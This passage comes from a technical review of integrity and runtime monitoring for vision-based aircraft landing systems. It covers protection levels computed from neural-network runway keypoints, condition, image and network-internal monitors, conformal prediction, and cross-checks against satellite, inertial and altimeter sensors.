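| Allowed probability of missing a fault | 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0125, or 1 in 80 |
| Largest undetected fault, λ | About 4.8 + 2.2 | About 7.0 |
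| Noise multiplier, k | Exceeded with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ | About 4.6 |

The value of λ is the least obvious. If a fault leaves a residual equal to the threshold of 4.8 standard deviations, noise will hide it about half the time. The residual must be about 2.2 standard deviations larger for noise to hide the fault only 1 time in 80.

The protection level is then 7.0 times the worst slope plus 4.6 times the noise. The simulated runway provides an example in metres. It is 50 m wide and 3 km long, and the aircraft is 2 km away on a 3-degree path. The camera's focal length is about 7,350 pixels, so the near end of the runway appears about 184 pixels wide. The noise is one pixel in each coordinate.

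If the network places one near corner 10 pixels too far out, the near end looks wider and the runway seems closer. Changes in the estimated height and pitch can keep both ends at the right level in the image, so only the width of the far end is inconsistent with the new distance. But the far end is 5 km away, and its width in the image barely changes when the aircraft moves. In a simplified calculation, the 10-pixel fault shifts the distance by about 106 m but leaves a residual of only 1.1 standard deviations. The slope is therefore about 95 m per standard deviation, which makes the fault term about 660 m. Noise adds about 70 m, for a total of about 730 m, which is in line with the paper's result of more than 700 m.

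### Comparing the results with alert limits

The bounds are much tighter sideways and in height. The table compares the simulated protection levels at 2 km with ICAO's alert limits for satellite guidance in Category I. Bruvik and colleagues give 24 m to 52 m for the two directions together when the full pose is estimated. The simplified calculation assigns the lower figure to sideways position and the higher one to height.

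| Direction | Full pose | Orientation supplied | Category I alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 24 m | 2.5 m | 40 m |
| Height | 52 m | 6 m | 10 m to 35 m |

If the camera's orientation has to be estimated along with its position, the height estimate would fail its limit at this distance. If another sensor supplies the orientation, the position estimate from the same four corners would pass in both directions, even against the strictest vertical limit. This is mainly because a small roll or turn of the aircraft moves the corners in nearly the same way as a change of position, so the two are hard to separate when the solver has to estimate both.

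However, the simulation treats the supplied orientation as perfect. At 2 km, a heading error of 0.1 degrees corresponds to 3.5 m sideways, which exceeds the 2.5 m bound. Some of that error would show up in the residuals, but an applicant would still have to add the orientation sensor's uncertainty and faults to the calculation.

The integrity budget of 10⁻⁵ is also looser than ICAO's 2 × 10⁻⁷. Tightening it to 10⁻⁷ increases both multipliers by a little under a quarter, which raises the 6 m bound to about 7.4 m. The bound grows so little for a hundredfold reduction in risk because a bell curve falls off extremely fast, so the result depends on the assumption that the errors follow one. The algorithm also applies its budgets to a single image, whereas ICAO's cover an approach or 15 seconds, during which false alarms can accumulate over many images.

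When the orientation is supplied, the protection level for distance along the approach is just under 140 m at 2 km. On a 3-degree path, being 140 m closer than expected lowers the correct height by about 7 m. Errors in distance and height can add up or partly cancel, so separate bounds on them do not directly bound the aircraft's deviation from the path. An autopilot that follows the path would need a protection level for that deviation.

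### More keypoints

The simplest way to tighten the bounds is to use more keypoints on the runway. Bruvik and colleagues calculate that, for the full pose at 1 km, the protection level for distance is over 400 m with four keypoints, about 32 m with 20 and less than 26 m with 30.

The first few keypoints added to the four runway corners reduce the protection level most. With only the corners, at 1 km, noise accounts for about 18 m of the protection level in the simplified calculation. The rest allows for an error in a near corner that is hard to detect from the other corners. Additional points along the runway edges would make that error easier to detect. As the number of keypoints n grows, the fault term shrinks roughly as n^(−3/4) and the noise term as n^(−1/2), so noise eventually becomes the larger term. Going from 20 points to 30 reduces the protection level by less than a fifth.

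Extra keypoints also let the software account for two faulty points at once. This takes at least five keypoints in total when the orientation is unknown. The bounds are wider than for a single fault because two faults can distort the position estimate more, but the difference between the two sets of bounds shrinks as keypoints are added.

The simulation gives every keypoint an independent error. Real points along one painted edge may all be wrong for the same reason, such as a strip of snow or a shadow, so 20 of them could provide far less information than 20 independent measurements. Bruvik and colleagues suggest using threshold markings and the angles of the runway's lines, which would at least provide different kinds of evidence.

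Close to the ground, lines are also more likely than corners to stay in view. In the Airbus training images described in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, 85% of the runway corners are visible, compared with 94% of the lines. In one example, both near corners are outside the picture, but four of the five lines are still visible. However, the left edge, right edge and centreline are parallel, so even all three together give no information about the distance to the runway's end. The paper measures how accurately the network finds lines in images but does not test whether this makes the position estimate more accurate.

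### What the stated uncertainty has to get right

Both terms of the protection level are proportional to the noise, so if the network estimates one pixel of noise when the true figure is two, the protection level is half what it should be. A network should overestimate its uncertainty rather than underestimate it, because the protection level then widens and remains a valid bound. Valentin and colleagues also recommend overestimating, but they argue that it keeps the test sensitive to faults. That reason is mistaken because, as they explain in the same passage, larger uncertainty estimates make the test less sensitive.

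Calibration checks mostly describe ordinary errors, but integrity depends on rare ones. Suppose three-quarters of a corner's errors come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the rest come from one with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The overall standard deviation is 1.7 pixels. An error beyond 4.6 times that would occur about once in 200,000 images if all the errors followed a single bell curve of that width, but it occurs about once in 500 with this mixture.

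Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, tested this mixture on simulated approaches. The fast linear method, which Bruvik and colleagues later used for their protection levels, performed poorly, and its stated uncertainties no longer matched its errors. Two methods that estimate position from hundreds of random samples stayed calibrated. But they took about 50 to 300 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for the linear method, so they would struggle to keep up with a camera that takes ten images a second.

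A common remedy in navigation is *overbounding*, which models the errors with a wider bell curve whose tails cover the real ones. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) describes both monitoring and overbounding as necessary for an acceptably low failure rate. In the mixture example, stating 3 pixels instead of 1.7 would cover the tail but make the protection level about 1.7 times as large.

Airbus's results suggest that errors in locating runway corners may be easier to model than this example implies. Klushyn and colleagues found that a bell curve fitted the tails of their network's errors badly on everyday photographs but much better on landing images, probably because runways all have a similar shape and are seldom hidden. They also added the uncertainty estimates to a finished network without changing the corners it marks, so a developer might not have to validate those corners again.

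However, the position uncertainties calculated from the corners were less accurate than the corner uncertainties themselves. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which breaks down at long range, and to the assumption that the camera's lens and mounting are known exactly. Better corner estimates would not correct an error in the mounting angle, so a developer also has to check the calibration of the final position uncertainties.

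Errors shared between corners are even more troublesome. Valentin and colleagues noticed in 2024 that real corner errors are sometimes correlated, and they simulated this with a correlation of 0.7. If each corner has a standard deviation of 1 pixel and the errors are independent, the average of the four has a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels. With the correlation, it rises to 0.88 pixels, while the differences between corners shrink to about 55% of their expected size. The corners therefore agree more closely than they would with independent errors, even though their shared error is larger. When the software ignored the correlation, it calculated a smaller uncertainty for its position estimates than their actual errors justified. It can allow for the correlation only if the developer has measured it.

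Errors also persist from one image to the next. For one real landing approach, Valentin and colleagues used only one measurement a second so that successive errors would be reasonably independent. A Kalman filter then halved the stated uncertainty, which remained roughly calibrated in each direction separately but not in all three jointly. A protection level based on the filtered position would therefore need its own calibration check.

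### Faults that the protection level leaves out

Every protection level depends on a list of possible faults. With four runway corners and an unknown orientation, the list contains only single-corner faults. The risk from two-corner faults counts toward the part of the integrity budget reserved for cases the monitor does not check.

The four corners form six pairs, so with a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per corner, the chance of two faults is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. That is negligible against the simulation's budget of 10⁻⁵, but it takes up 60% of a budget of 10⁻⁷. It is 60 times a budget of 10⁻⁹, so the calculation cannot produce a protection level there. This rules out the four-corner version for an automatic landing at the strictest level, however accurate the corners are. If another sensor supplies the orientation, two good corners are enough to determine the position, so the software can in principle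 add two-corner faults to its list without extra keypoints.

The assumption that corners fail independently is probably too optimistic. A network that misplaces one end of the runway will usually misplace both corners of that end, as in the 184 m example. If one corner fault in 100 is accompanied by a fault in a second corner, the probability of a two-corner fault is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 40 times a budget of 10⁻⁷.

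The residual test can still catch such a fault, as it did in the 2025 experiment, but whether it does depends on the view. If the far end is 184 m too close, the simplified calculation for the simulated camera at 2 km gives a residual of only about two standard deviations, well below the threshold. The height would then be wrong by only about 3 m, so the missed fault would be fairly harmless. A different pair of corners or a different distance could give a worse result, and the single-fault protection level would not cover it.

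The fault probability is an assumption, and Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. If the true rate is 10⁻³ per corner instead of 10⁻⁴, the allowance for single faults grows by only about 15%, but the chance of two faults grows a hundredfold to 6 × 10⁻⁶, most of even the 10⁻⁵ budget. The protection level is therefore far more robust to an error in the rate of single faults than in the rate of simultaneous ones.

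The linear approximation is another weak point because it is accurate only for small errors. At 2 km, the protection level for distance is over 700 m, more than a third of the distance. This suggests that four corners cannot reliably measure the distance, and 700 m may not be a trustworthy bound on the error. When the orientation is supplied, the bounds are a few metres and depend less on the approximation. All these results come from simulated corners, and the researchers have not yet tested the protection levels on real images.

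The test cannot detect wrong corners at any threshold if they still form a possible view of the runway. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely if they are perfectly correlated. Bruvik and colleagues show mathematically that if a fault may take any form, the protection level is infinite, because some faults shift the position estimate without leaving a residual. The protection level becomes finite only if the developer rules out such faults.

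Parallel runways show why a developer cannot simply rule out errors that leave s low. If the network accurately marks an identical runway 200 m to one side, s is as low as on a good approach, and the protection level may be 2.5 m while the true error is 200 m. If this happens once in a million approaches, its rate alone is ten times a budget of 10⁻⁷. An error in the runway database can have a similar effect, because the check takes the database's coordinates as correct. To catch either error, the system needs information from outside the image, such as an independent estimate of the aircraft's position.

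## How well do monitors of conditions, images and network behaviour work?

The residual test uses only the corners that the network has marked. Other monitors check the flight conditions, the image as a whole, or the values inside the network. When Dario and colleagues ran one of each on runway images, the three together caught about 48% of the network's errors and rejected about 39% of its correct outputs. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors.

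### Three kinds of monitor

An *ODD monitor* uses rules to check whether the aircraft is in the conditions the network was designed for. An *OOD monitor* checks whether the image resembles the training images. Both can run before the network processes the image. A *model-scope monitor* runs during or after processing and looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or output. A network's *scope* is the set of inputs for which its output is correct.

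EASA's objective for monitoring inputs covers monitors of conditions and images. Its objectives for outputs and confidence call for model-scope monitors, which include the residual test and any limit on the size of the uncertainty ellipses.

Researchers often call methods that read a network's internal values "OOD detectors". Dario and colleagues classify them as model-scope monitors, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network mishandling an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

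### Flight conditions: the approach cone

The ODD monitor in the experiment takes the aircraft's position and orientation from other sensors, converts the position into a distance and two angles relative to the runway, and compares six numbers with fixed limits.

| Quantity | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees |
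| Angle to either side of the centreline | Up to 4 degrees |
| Roll | Up to 10 degrees either way |
| Pitch | 8 degrees nose-down to level |
| Yaw | Up to 10 degrees either way |

At 2 nautical miles, an aircraft inside this cone is between 142 m and 246 m above the runway and no more than 259 m to the side. Engineers can verify such rules the same way they verify ordinary flight software, so this kind of monitor is the easiest to certify.

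The monitor's weakness is that it needs the aircraft's position, which the camera is supposed to provide. Dario and colleagues assume a satellite receiver and, in their experiment, use the exact position stored with each image. The cargo aircraft with jammed satellite signals would need another source. Taking the position from the camera would make the check circular, because a badly wrong pose can still lie inside the cone.

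The full ODD also requires that the aircraft be inside the cone of only one runway. Suppose two parallel runways are 200 m apart and start level with each other. An aircraft lined up with one stays inside the other's cone until it is about 1.5 nautical miles away, so the rule would exclude the first half of the approach. This gives some protection against following the wrong runway, but it removes guidance at the airports where that mistake is most likely. Closer in, both runways may still appear in the camera image.

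### The image: four properties with limits

The OOD monitor reduces each image to four numbers, each between 0 and 1. Dario and colleagues adapted this method from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). Torens and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), chose the properties these numbers measure after interviewing experts on machine perception.

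- Brightness is the average grey level. A very low value suggests underexposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
- Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 grey levels. It is 0 if every pixel is the same grey and 1 if all levels are equally common, so low contrast gives a low value.
- The edge value is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change in brightness.

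The developer calculates the four properties for every training image, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of each, and sets limits that exclude the extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. In flight, the software calculates the same properties for each new image and rejects the image if any property falls outside its limits.

The four numbers are averages over the whole image. A distant runway measuring 30 by 60 pixels covers only 0.4% of a 640 by 640 pixel image, so a patch of fog could hide it completely and barely change any of them. The monitor also checks each number separately, so it misses combinations such as a brightness and a saturation that are each normal but never occur together. Torens and colleagues suggest a distance measure that accounts for such correlations.

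### The network: boxes around its internal values

The model-scope monitor uses *box abstraction*, a method from *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019). As an image passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers. The developer picks one layer and records its list for each training image. The developer then groups similar lists into clusters and finds the lowest and highest value at each position in the list for each cluster. These limits define the cluster's box. In flight, the monitor accepts an output if the layer's numbers fall inside at least one box.

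Clustering matters because a single box around all the values would contain too much empty space. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, near (2, 8) for close runways and near (8, 2) for distant ones. A single box around both groups would also accept (5, 5) and (8, 8), which the network never produced in training. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) also describes how a single box can enclose the values from an out-of-distribution image. Two small boxes would exclude both points, but too many small boxes would make the monitor reject harmless variation.

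Dario and colleagues took their numbers from the last layer before the output, one list for each runway the network detected. They built the boxes only from correct detections, so that the monitor would not learn to accept the network's training errors.

### What the monitors caught on ordinary images

The network in the experiment was a small, fast object detector that draws a rectangle around the runway. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all from inside the approach cone, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, some from outside the cone. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a false rectangle. To count as correct, a rectangle had to overlap the true one closely; one of the right size would fail if shifted sideways by more than about 18% of its width.

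By this measure, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. In the paper, the monitors together caught errors on 9.7% of all images and rejected correct outputs on 31.1%. The table converts such figures into shares of the errors and of the correct outputs. The last column shows how often the network was wrong on the images the monitors did not reject.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
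|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model-scope | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The ODD and OOD monitors rejected correct outputs almost as often as errors, so they did little better than chance. Only the model-scope monitor rejected errors clearly more often than correct outputs. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught more errors, but it also removed so many correct outputs that the accepted images were no more reliable than without it.

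Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But three monitors with statistically independent rejections would have caught about 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% observed. The result therefore shows that the monitors overlap little, but not that each one catches a particular kind of error.

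Set against an integrity budget that lets a monitor miss 1 dangerous fault in 10,000, missing half is hopeless. The two figures measure different things, however. Many of the errors are rectangles that are slightly off, which may not produce a dangerous position, and the experiment scores single images, not approaches. In many other cases, the network found nothing. Its reported precision and recall imply that it drew no rectangle at all on at least 220 images, or about half of the errors. A landing system that finds no runway loses its guidance, which is a continuity problem, but it doesn't mislead anyone. (The error count itself is slightly inconsistent. The recall implies that the network failed to locate the runway on 21.9% of the images, which is more than the total error rate of 20.2%.)

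The false alarms are harder to explain away. Dario and colleagues themselves consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

### Noise, fog and frosted glass

The researchers then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, and ran the OOD and model-scope monitors again. The ODD monitor could not have detected the damage, because the recorded position stayed the same. The table converts some of the results in the same way as before.

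| Damage | Network wrong | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct outputs rejected | Model-scope: errors caught | Model-scope: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% | Over 99% | 12% | 17% |
| Noise, severe | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Defocus blur, mild | 25% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Defocus blur, severe | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog, mild | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
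| Fog, severe | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, mild | 27% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Frosted blur, severe | 41% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |

The OOD monitor caught every error in noisy and strongly blurred images, but only because it rejected nearly all of those images. This is the right response to severe noise, since the network was wrong four times out of five. With mild noise, the monitor discarded two correct outputs for every error. Dario and colleagues accept this loss because they consider such damage rare.

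The OOD monitor failed on frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. At medium severity the network's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, yet the monitor caught only 16% of the errors and rejected a larger share of the correct outputs. This is probably because frosted blur scrambles neighbouring pixels, which breaks up the runway's outline but keeps the picture's overall brightness and colour and many of its small sharp edges. Noise adds edges everywhere and defocus removes them, so both are easy to detect from the edge value.

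The model-scope monitor also did badly on noisy images, where it was more likely to reject a correct output than an error. It checks the rectangles that the network draws, so if noise mostly makes the network miss the runway, there is usually nothing to check. A designer could cover these cases without any box abstraction by treating "no runway found" as an alert.

### Why an unfamiliar image is not the same as a wrong output

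In every row of the table, the OOD monitor rejected similar shares of errors and correct outputs. This is to be expected, because the monitor examines the image but not the network's output.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong task. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor raises a false alarm when it rejects an unfamiliar image that the network would have handled correctly. Even a perfect OOD monitor will miss any errors the network makes on images much like its training data.

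One of their examples is a network that sorts small pictures into classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It classified 93.7% of the original test pictures correctly. When the researchers brightened the pictures by a factor of two, accuracy fell to 80.4%, and at a factor of four it fell to 37.9%. It is unclear when the pictures stop being familiar. A monitor that rejected everything brightened by a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. It would also accept all the original pictures, including the 6.3% that the network got wrong.

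Guérin and colleagues tested six monitoring methods on 27 collections of unfamiliar pictures, with two network designs. They found that a very good score for spotting unfamiliar pictures can give a false impression of safety, and that such scores do not show which monitor catches errors best. They recommend scoring monitors on the network's actual errors, as Dario and colleagues later did for runways. Under that scoring, the best monitor may differ from one network to the next, so a developer who retrains the network has to test the monitor again.

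OOD monitors may still be worth keeping because a test set contains only the errors that someone thought to include, and a monitor tuned to those may miss a new kind. Rejecting any image that looks unusual is a precaution that doesn't require predicting how the network will fail. Its value depends on how often unusual but harmless images occur in service, and on whether the aircraft has other guidance when they do.

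### Looking for runway features inside the network

A newer model-scope monitor is meant to establish what the network has recognised. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network that divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. They found 512 recurring patterns in these descriptions, and each patch's description can be approximated using only a few of them.

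The training images came from two flight simulators and two satellite image services. The researchers classed patterns that behaved the same way in all four sources as *content*, such as runway edges or threshold markings, and patterns that varied with the source as *style*, such as haze or colouring. The part of the network that calculates the corner positions relied almost entirely on content, which is some evidence that the network had learned to recognise runways rather than the quirks of one simulator.

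The monitor checks which patterns are active and rejects the output if too few runway features are present. It uses 34 of the 512 patterns, 78% of which are content patterns. On an artificial test set, its area under the ROC curve was 0.96. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, and random scoring would give 0.5.

A landing monitor has to work at very low error rates, and a score of 0.96 is a poor guide to performance there. If the suspicion scores of good and bad images followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that score that missed only 1 bad image in 1,000 would reject about 73% of the good ones. If it rejected only 1 good image in 1,000, it would miss about 73% of the bad ones. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the actual rates could differ.

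Valentin and colleagues also use "model scope" differently from Guérin and colleagues. Their monitor checks whether the network has found enough runway features, not whether the output is correct. It would accept the result if the network found every feature of the wrong parallel runway.

### Flight tests of condition monitoring on a drone

Torens and colleagues tested their monitors in flight, but on a different task. Their network detects people on a landing pad so that an air taxi can abort its landing if someone is in the way. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone 12 times at Cochstedt airport in Germany, with mannequins on the ground for every flight except the first. The operational design domain (ODD) covered heights of 20 m to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. They deliberately broke these limits on several flights, for example by flying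 at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

The team recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587 by hand. The network detected 51% of the mannequins in the whole sample, and 74% of its detections were correct. For the images inside the ODD, these figures were 87% and 96%.

This improvement is far larger than the one in the runway experiment, where the error rate was 22% outside the approach cone and just under 20% inside it. The difference is probably because the mannequin test went further beyond its limits. A mannequin seen from 80 m is less than half as wide in the image as one seen from the middle of the permitted range, whereas a runway looks much the same from slightly outside the cone as from inside it. A rule about flight conditions is useful to the extent that the network performs worse beyond the rule's limits, which a developer can measure before choosing them.

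Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and no rule about height or speed could have caught those errors. The study doesn't report how many correct detections the monitor discarded. The researchers applied the limits to the recorded images afterwards and didn't connect the monitor to the autopilot.

On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge value stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the flights inside the ODD, so any limit between the two would have separated the flights perfectly. Heavy blur was easy to detect, as in the runway experiment. The test did not cover slight blur, which could still shift a runway corner by a pixel or two.

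### Rules about time: NASA's taxiing monitor

The monitors described so far judge each image separately. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022), from NASA's Ames Research Center and Boeing, added rules about how outputs behave over time. They worked with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. They ran all the tests in a flight simulator.

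Some of the rules tolerate brief errors. For instance, a heading estimate may leave its permitted range for less than two seconds, but a large error that lasts about 10 seconds raises an alarm. Another rule could allow at most three brief excursions in 20 seconds. If a rule is broken, a switch disconnects the network and hands control to a simpler backup, which may just stop the aircraft.

The engineers found sensible limits by simulating many taxi runs under varied conditions. The network reliably kept the aircraft within 40 feet (12 m) of the centreline only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., a limit that a monitor can enforce with a clock. Images taken earlier in the day were darker than those in training, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture.

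They also simulated dirt on the lens. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the network fail. Their monitor therefore compares the position of the dirt with a map of the sensitive areas and raises an alarm only if the overlap is large and persists. A cruder monitor that shut the network down for any spot above a certain size would cause many false alarms. A follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023), uses similar maps to switch between two networks, one of which is less accurate overall but works better with dirt on the lens. Neither paper reports how many failures the monitor catches or how many false alarms it raises.

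The 10-second tolerance would need to be shorter for a landing. In 10 seconds, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 50 m, while an airliner on approach covers 700 m. Ten seconds is also longer than the six-second time to alert for Category I satellite guidance, and even a two-second tolerance would use up the whole time to alert for a Category III ILS.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

None of these monitors provides a probability that an accepted output is correct. *Conformal prediction* does provide a probability and, unlike the protection levels for runway corners, does not assume that errors follow a bell curve. It adds a margin to each output, based on how large the errors were on a separate set of labelled images.

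*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to the rectangle that a network draws around the runway, which should enclose all four corners. For each calibration image, the researchers measured how far each side of the rectangle would have to move outward to enclose the whole runway. They then enlarged every new rectangle by margins that would have been enough for most of the calibration images. The guarantee is

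P(the enlarged rectangle contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the developer is willing to accept. The researchers chose α = 0.3 and divided it equally among the four sides, so each margin had to be enough in 92.5% of cases. With 999 calibration images, for example, the margin for the left side would be the 925th smallest of the 999 distances measured for that side.

The enlarged rectangles contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, depending on the network and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the rectangle's size. These rates exceed the guaranteed 70% because dividing α among the sides is a conservative approximation. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. On a score that counts a detection only if the rectangle overlaps the runway well and encloses all of it, the original rectangles scored about 1% and the enlarged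 ones 53% to 57%.

The guarantee covers only the rectangle, so a correct rectangle can still lead to a wrong pose. The reported coverage is for rectangles the network drew and excludes runways it missed. Each image in the dataset has only one labelled runway, so the experiment could not test whether the network confuses parallel runways. The probability is an average over all images, so it does not meet ICAO's integrity requirement, which applies to any approach.

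It also rests on an assumption called *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration images and the new ones would be statistically indistinguishable if shuffled together. Images from a new kind of weather break this assumption, and the method cannot detect this. The method also cannot act as a monitor by itself, because the margins are set in advance. A foggy image gets the same number of extra pixels, or the same percentage, as a clear one. An OOD monitor could help to keep the images within the calibrated conditions, but it would have to detect the changes that matter, and the simple monitor in the runway experiment often failed to do so.

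An error rate of 30% is far too high for landing, and lowering it takes much more data. Because the method divides the risk among four sides, it needs at least 4/α − 1 calibration images for an error rate of α. With fewer, it would have to use a margin larger than any it has measured. The paper's entire test set of 2,315 images could support an error rate of about 1 in 580 at best. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 40,000 images, and 10⁻⁷ would take about 40 million. Successive frames from one approach could not supply these images, because they violate the assumption of exchangeability.

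## Can other sensors check the camera?

Other sensors can reveal errors that the image alone cannot, such as an accurate fix on the wrong parallel runway. Satellite and inertial positions easily expose a sideways error of 200 m, even a couple of minutes after the satellite signals are lost. Errors of 10 or 20 m are much harder to catch, partly because the other sensors have their own errors and partly because sources that seem separate may depend on the same database, clock or weather.

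### What each sensor can confirm

The camera measures the aircraft's position relative to the runway, while a satellite receiver gives latitude, longitude and height. To compare the two, the software adds the camera's measurement to the runway's coordinates from a database. If the standard deviation of the sideways error is 2 m for the camera and 3 m for the receiver, the difference between their sideways positions should have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 m. Noise could therefore easily explain a difference of 4 m, but not one of 200 m.

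An inertial unit, which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, measures how the aircraft has moved. An airliner on approach covers about 350 m in five seconds. If the inertial unit measures that distance but two position estimates from the camera, taken five seconds apart, differ by 410 m, at least one estimate is wrong. But if the network has followed the wrong runway from the start, the changes in position are correct even though the positions are wrong. The inertial unit can reveal that error only if it had a good position before the camera found a runway.

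A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground directly below by timing a radio echo. Suppose the camera's estimate places the aircraft 2 km from the runway and 105 m above it, and a terrain database lists the ground there as 20 m lower than the runway. The altimeter should read 125 m. If it reads 140 m, the 15 m discrepancy could come from the camera, the altimeter or the database. On ground with a 5% slope, a 140 m error in the camera's distance estimate would also make the software look up a ground height that is 7 m off.

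A barometric altimeter needs no terrain data, but if the crew sets its reference pressure wrong by one hectopascal, the reading shifts by about 8 m. Altimeters don't measure sideways position, so they cannot distinguish two parallel runways at the same elevation.

A single camera is worst at measuring distance, which lidar measures directly with laser pulses. Airbus' *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes an air-to-air refuelling project that combined lidar, several types of camera and precise satellite positioning, all of which are also used for vision-based landing.

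### Solution separation, with numbers

*Solution separation* turns these comparisons into a single method for any number of sources. Like the residual test, it comes from satellite navigation. The software calculates the position from all the sources, then recalculates it with each source left out in turn. A faulty source pulls the full solution away from the solution that omits it.

Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of the full solution and σᵢ that of the solution without source i. If the sources' errors are independent and the software weights each source by its accuracy, the difference between the two solutions has a standard deviation of

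√(σᵢ² − σ₀²).

The variances subtract because the two solutions share most of their data.

Suppose an aircraft is close to the centreline, but the camera puts it 18 m to the right. The satellite receiver puts it 1 m to the right, and the inertial unit, last corrected 50 seconds ago, puts it 2 m to the left. The standard deviations are 2 m for the camera, 3 m for the receiver and 6 m for the inertial unit. The camera has the most weight, so the full solution is 11.7 m to the right, with a standard deviation of 1.6 m. The thresholds below limit false alarms from all three tests together to about 1 in 100,000.

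| Source left out | Position from the others | Standard deviation | Difference from the full solution | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.4 m right | 2.7 m | 11.3 m | 10.0 m | Alert |
| Satellites | 16.0 m right | 1.9 m | 4.3 m | 4.7 m | Pass |
| Inertial unit | 12.8 m right | 1.7 m | 1.1 m | 2.1 m | Pass |

Only the test that omits the camera fails, so the software can drop the camera and continue with the other two.

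The method also gives a protection level. If the camera is faulty but the test passes, the full solution is at most 10 m from the camera-free solution, which has only its own noise to account for. The bound is therefore

PLᵢ = Tᵢ + k × σᵢ,

where Tᵢ is the threshold and k depends on how often the monitor may miss a fault. If that is 1 in 10,000, k is about 3.7 and the protection level is 10.0 + 3.7 × 2.7, or about 20 m. This is well within the Category I limit of 40 m, but it exceeds the 16 m that remained for all sideways errors in the earlier example of an automatic landing.

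A better camera would not lower this protection level. If the standard deviation of the camera's error fell to 1 m, the protection level would rise slightly, to about 22 m, because the full solution would follow the camera more closely. To lower it, a designer has to improve the sensors that check the camera.

### Combining sensors can hide a fault

Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, warn against applying satellite navigation methods to cameras without adapting them. A satellite receiver searches for a signal whose exact structure is known in advance, whereas a camera records whatever is in front of it. More than half of the features that software extracts from an image may be misplaced. If 60% share the same error, a test that rejects the minority will discard the correct ones.

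Pairing features with the wrong landmarks adds many more possible faults. Four corners can be matched to four known points in 24 ways, and 20 keypoints in more than 10¹⁸, so a monitor cannot check every pairing. A poor starting guess can also make the solver fail. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, one led to a wrong pose even though all five points were measured exactly and matched correctly. If a landing system takes its starting guess from a satellite receiver, a satellite error could therefore corrupt the position computed from the camera images.

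Adding a camera can make the position estimate less accurate. Zhu and colleagues cite road tests in which combining the camera with satellite positioning was at times less accurate than satellite positioning alone, probably because the assumed camera errors did not match the real ones.

A slowly growing error in one sensor can also pull the position estimate of a Kalman filter that combines all the sensors away from the true position. Suppose the camera's position estimate drifts sideways by 0.5 m per second, and ten times a second the filter moves its own estimate a tenth of the way towards the camera's. The filter trails the camera by only about 0.5 m, so a test that compares the two never raises an alarm. After 40 seconds, both are about 20 m off. Solution separation can detect this error if the software also runs a filter that never receives camera data.

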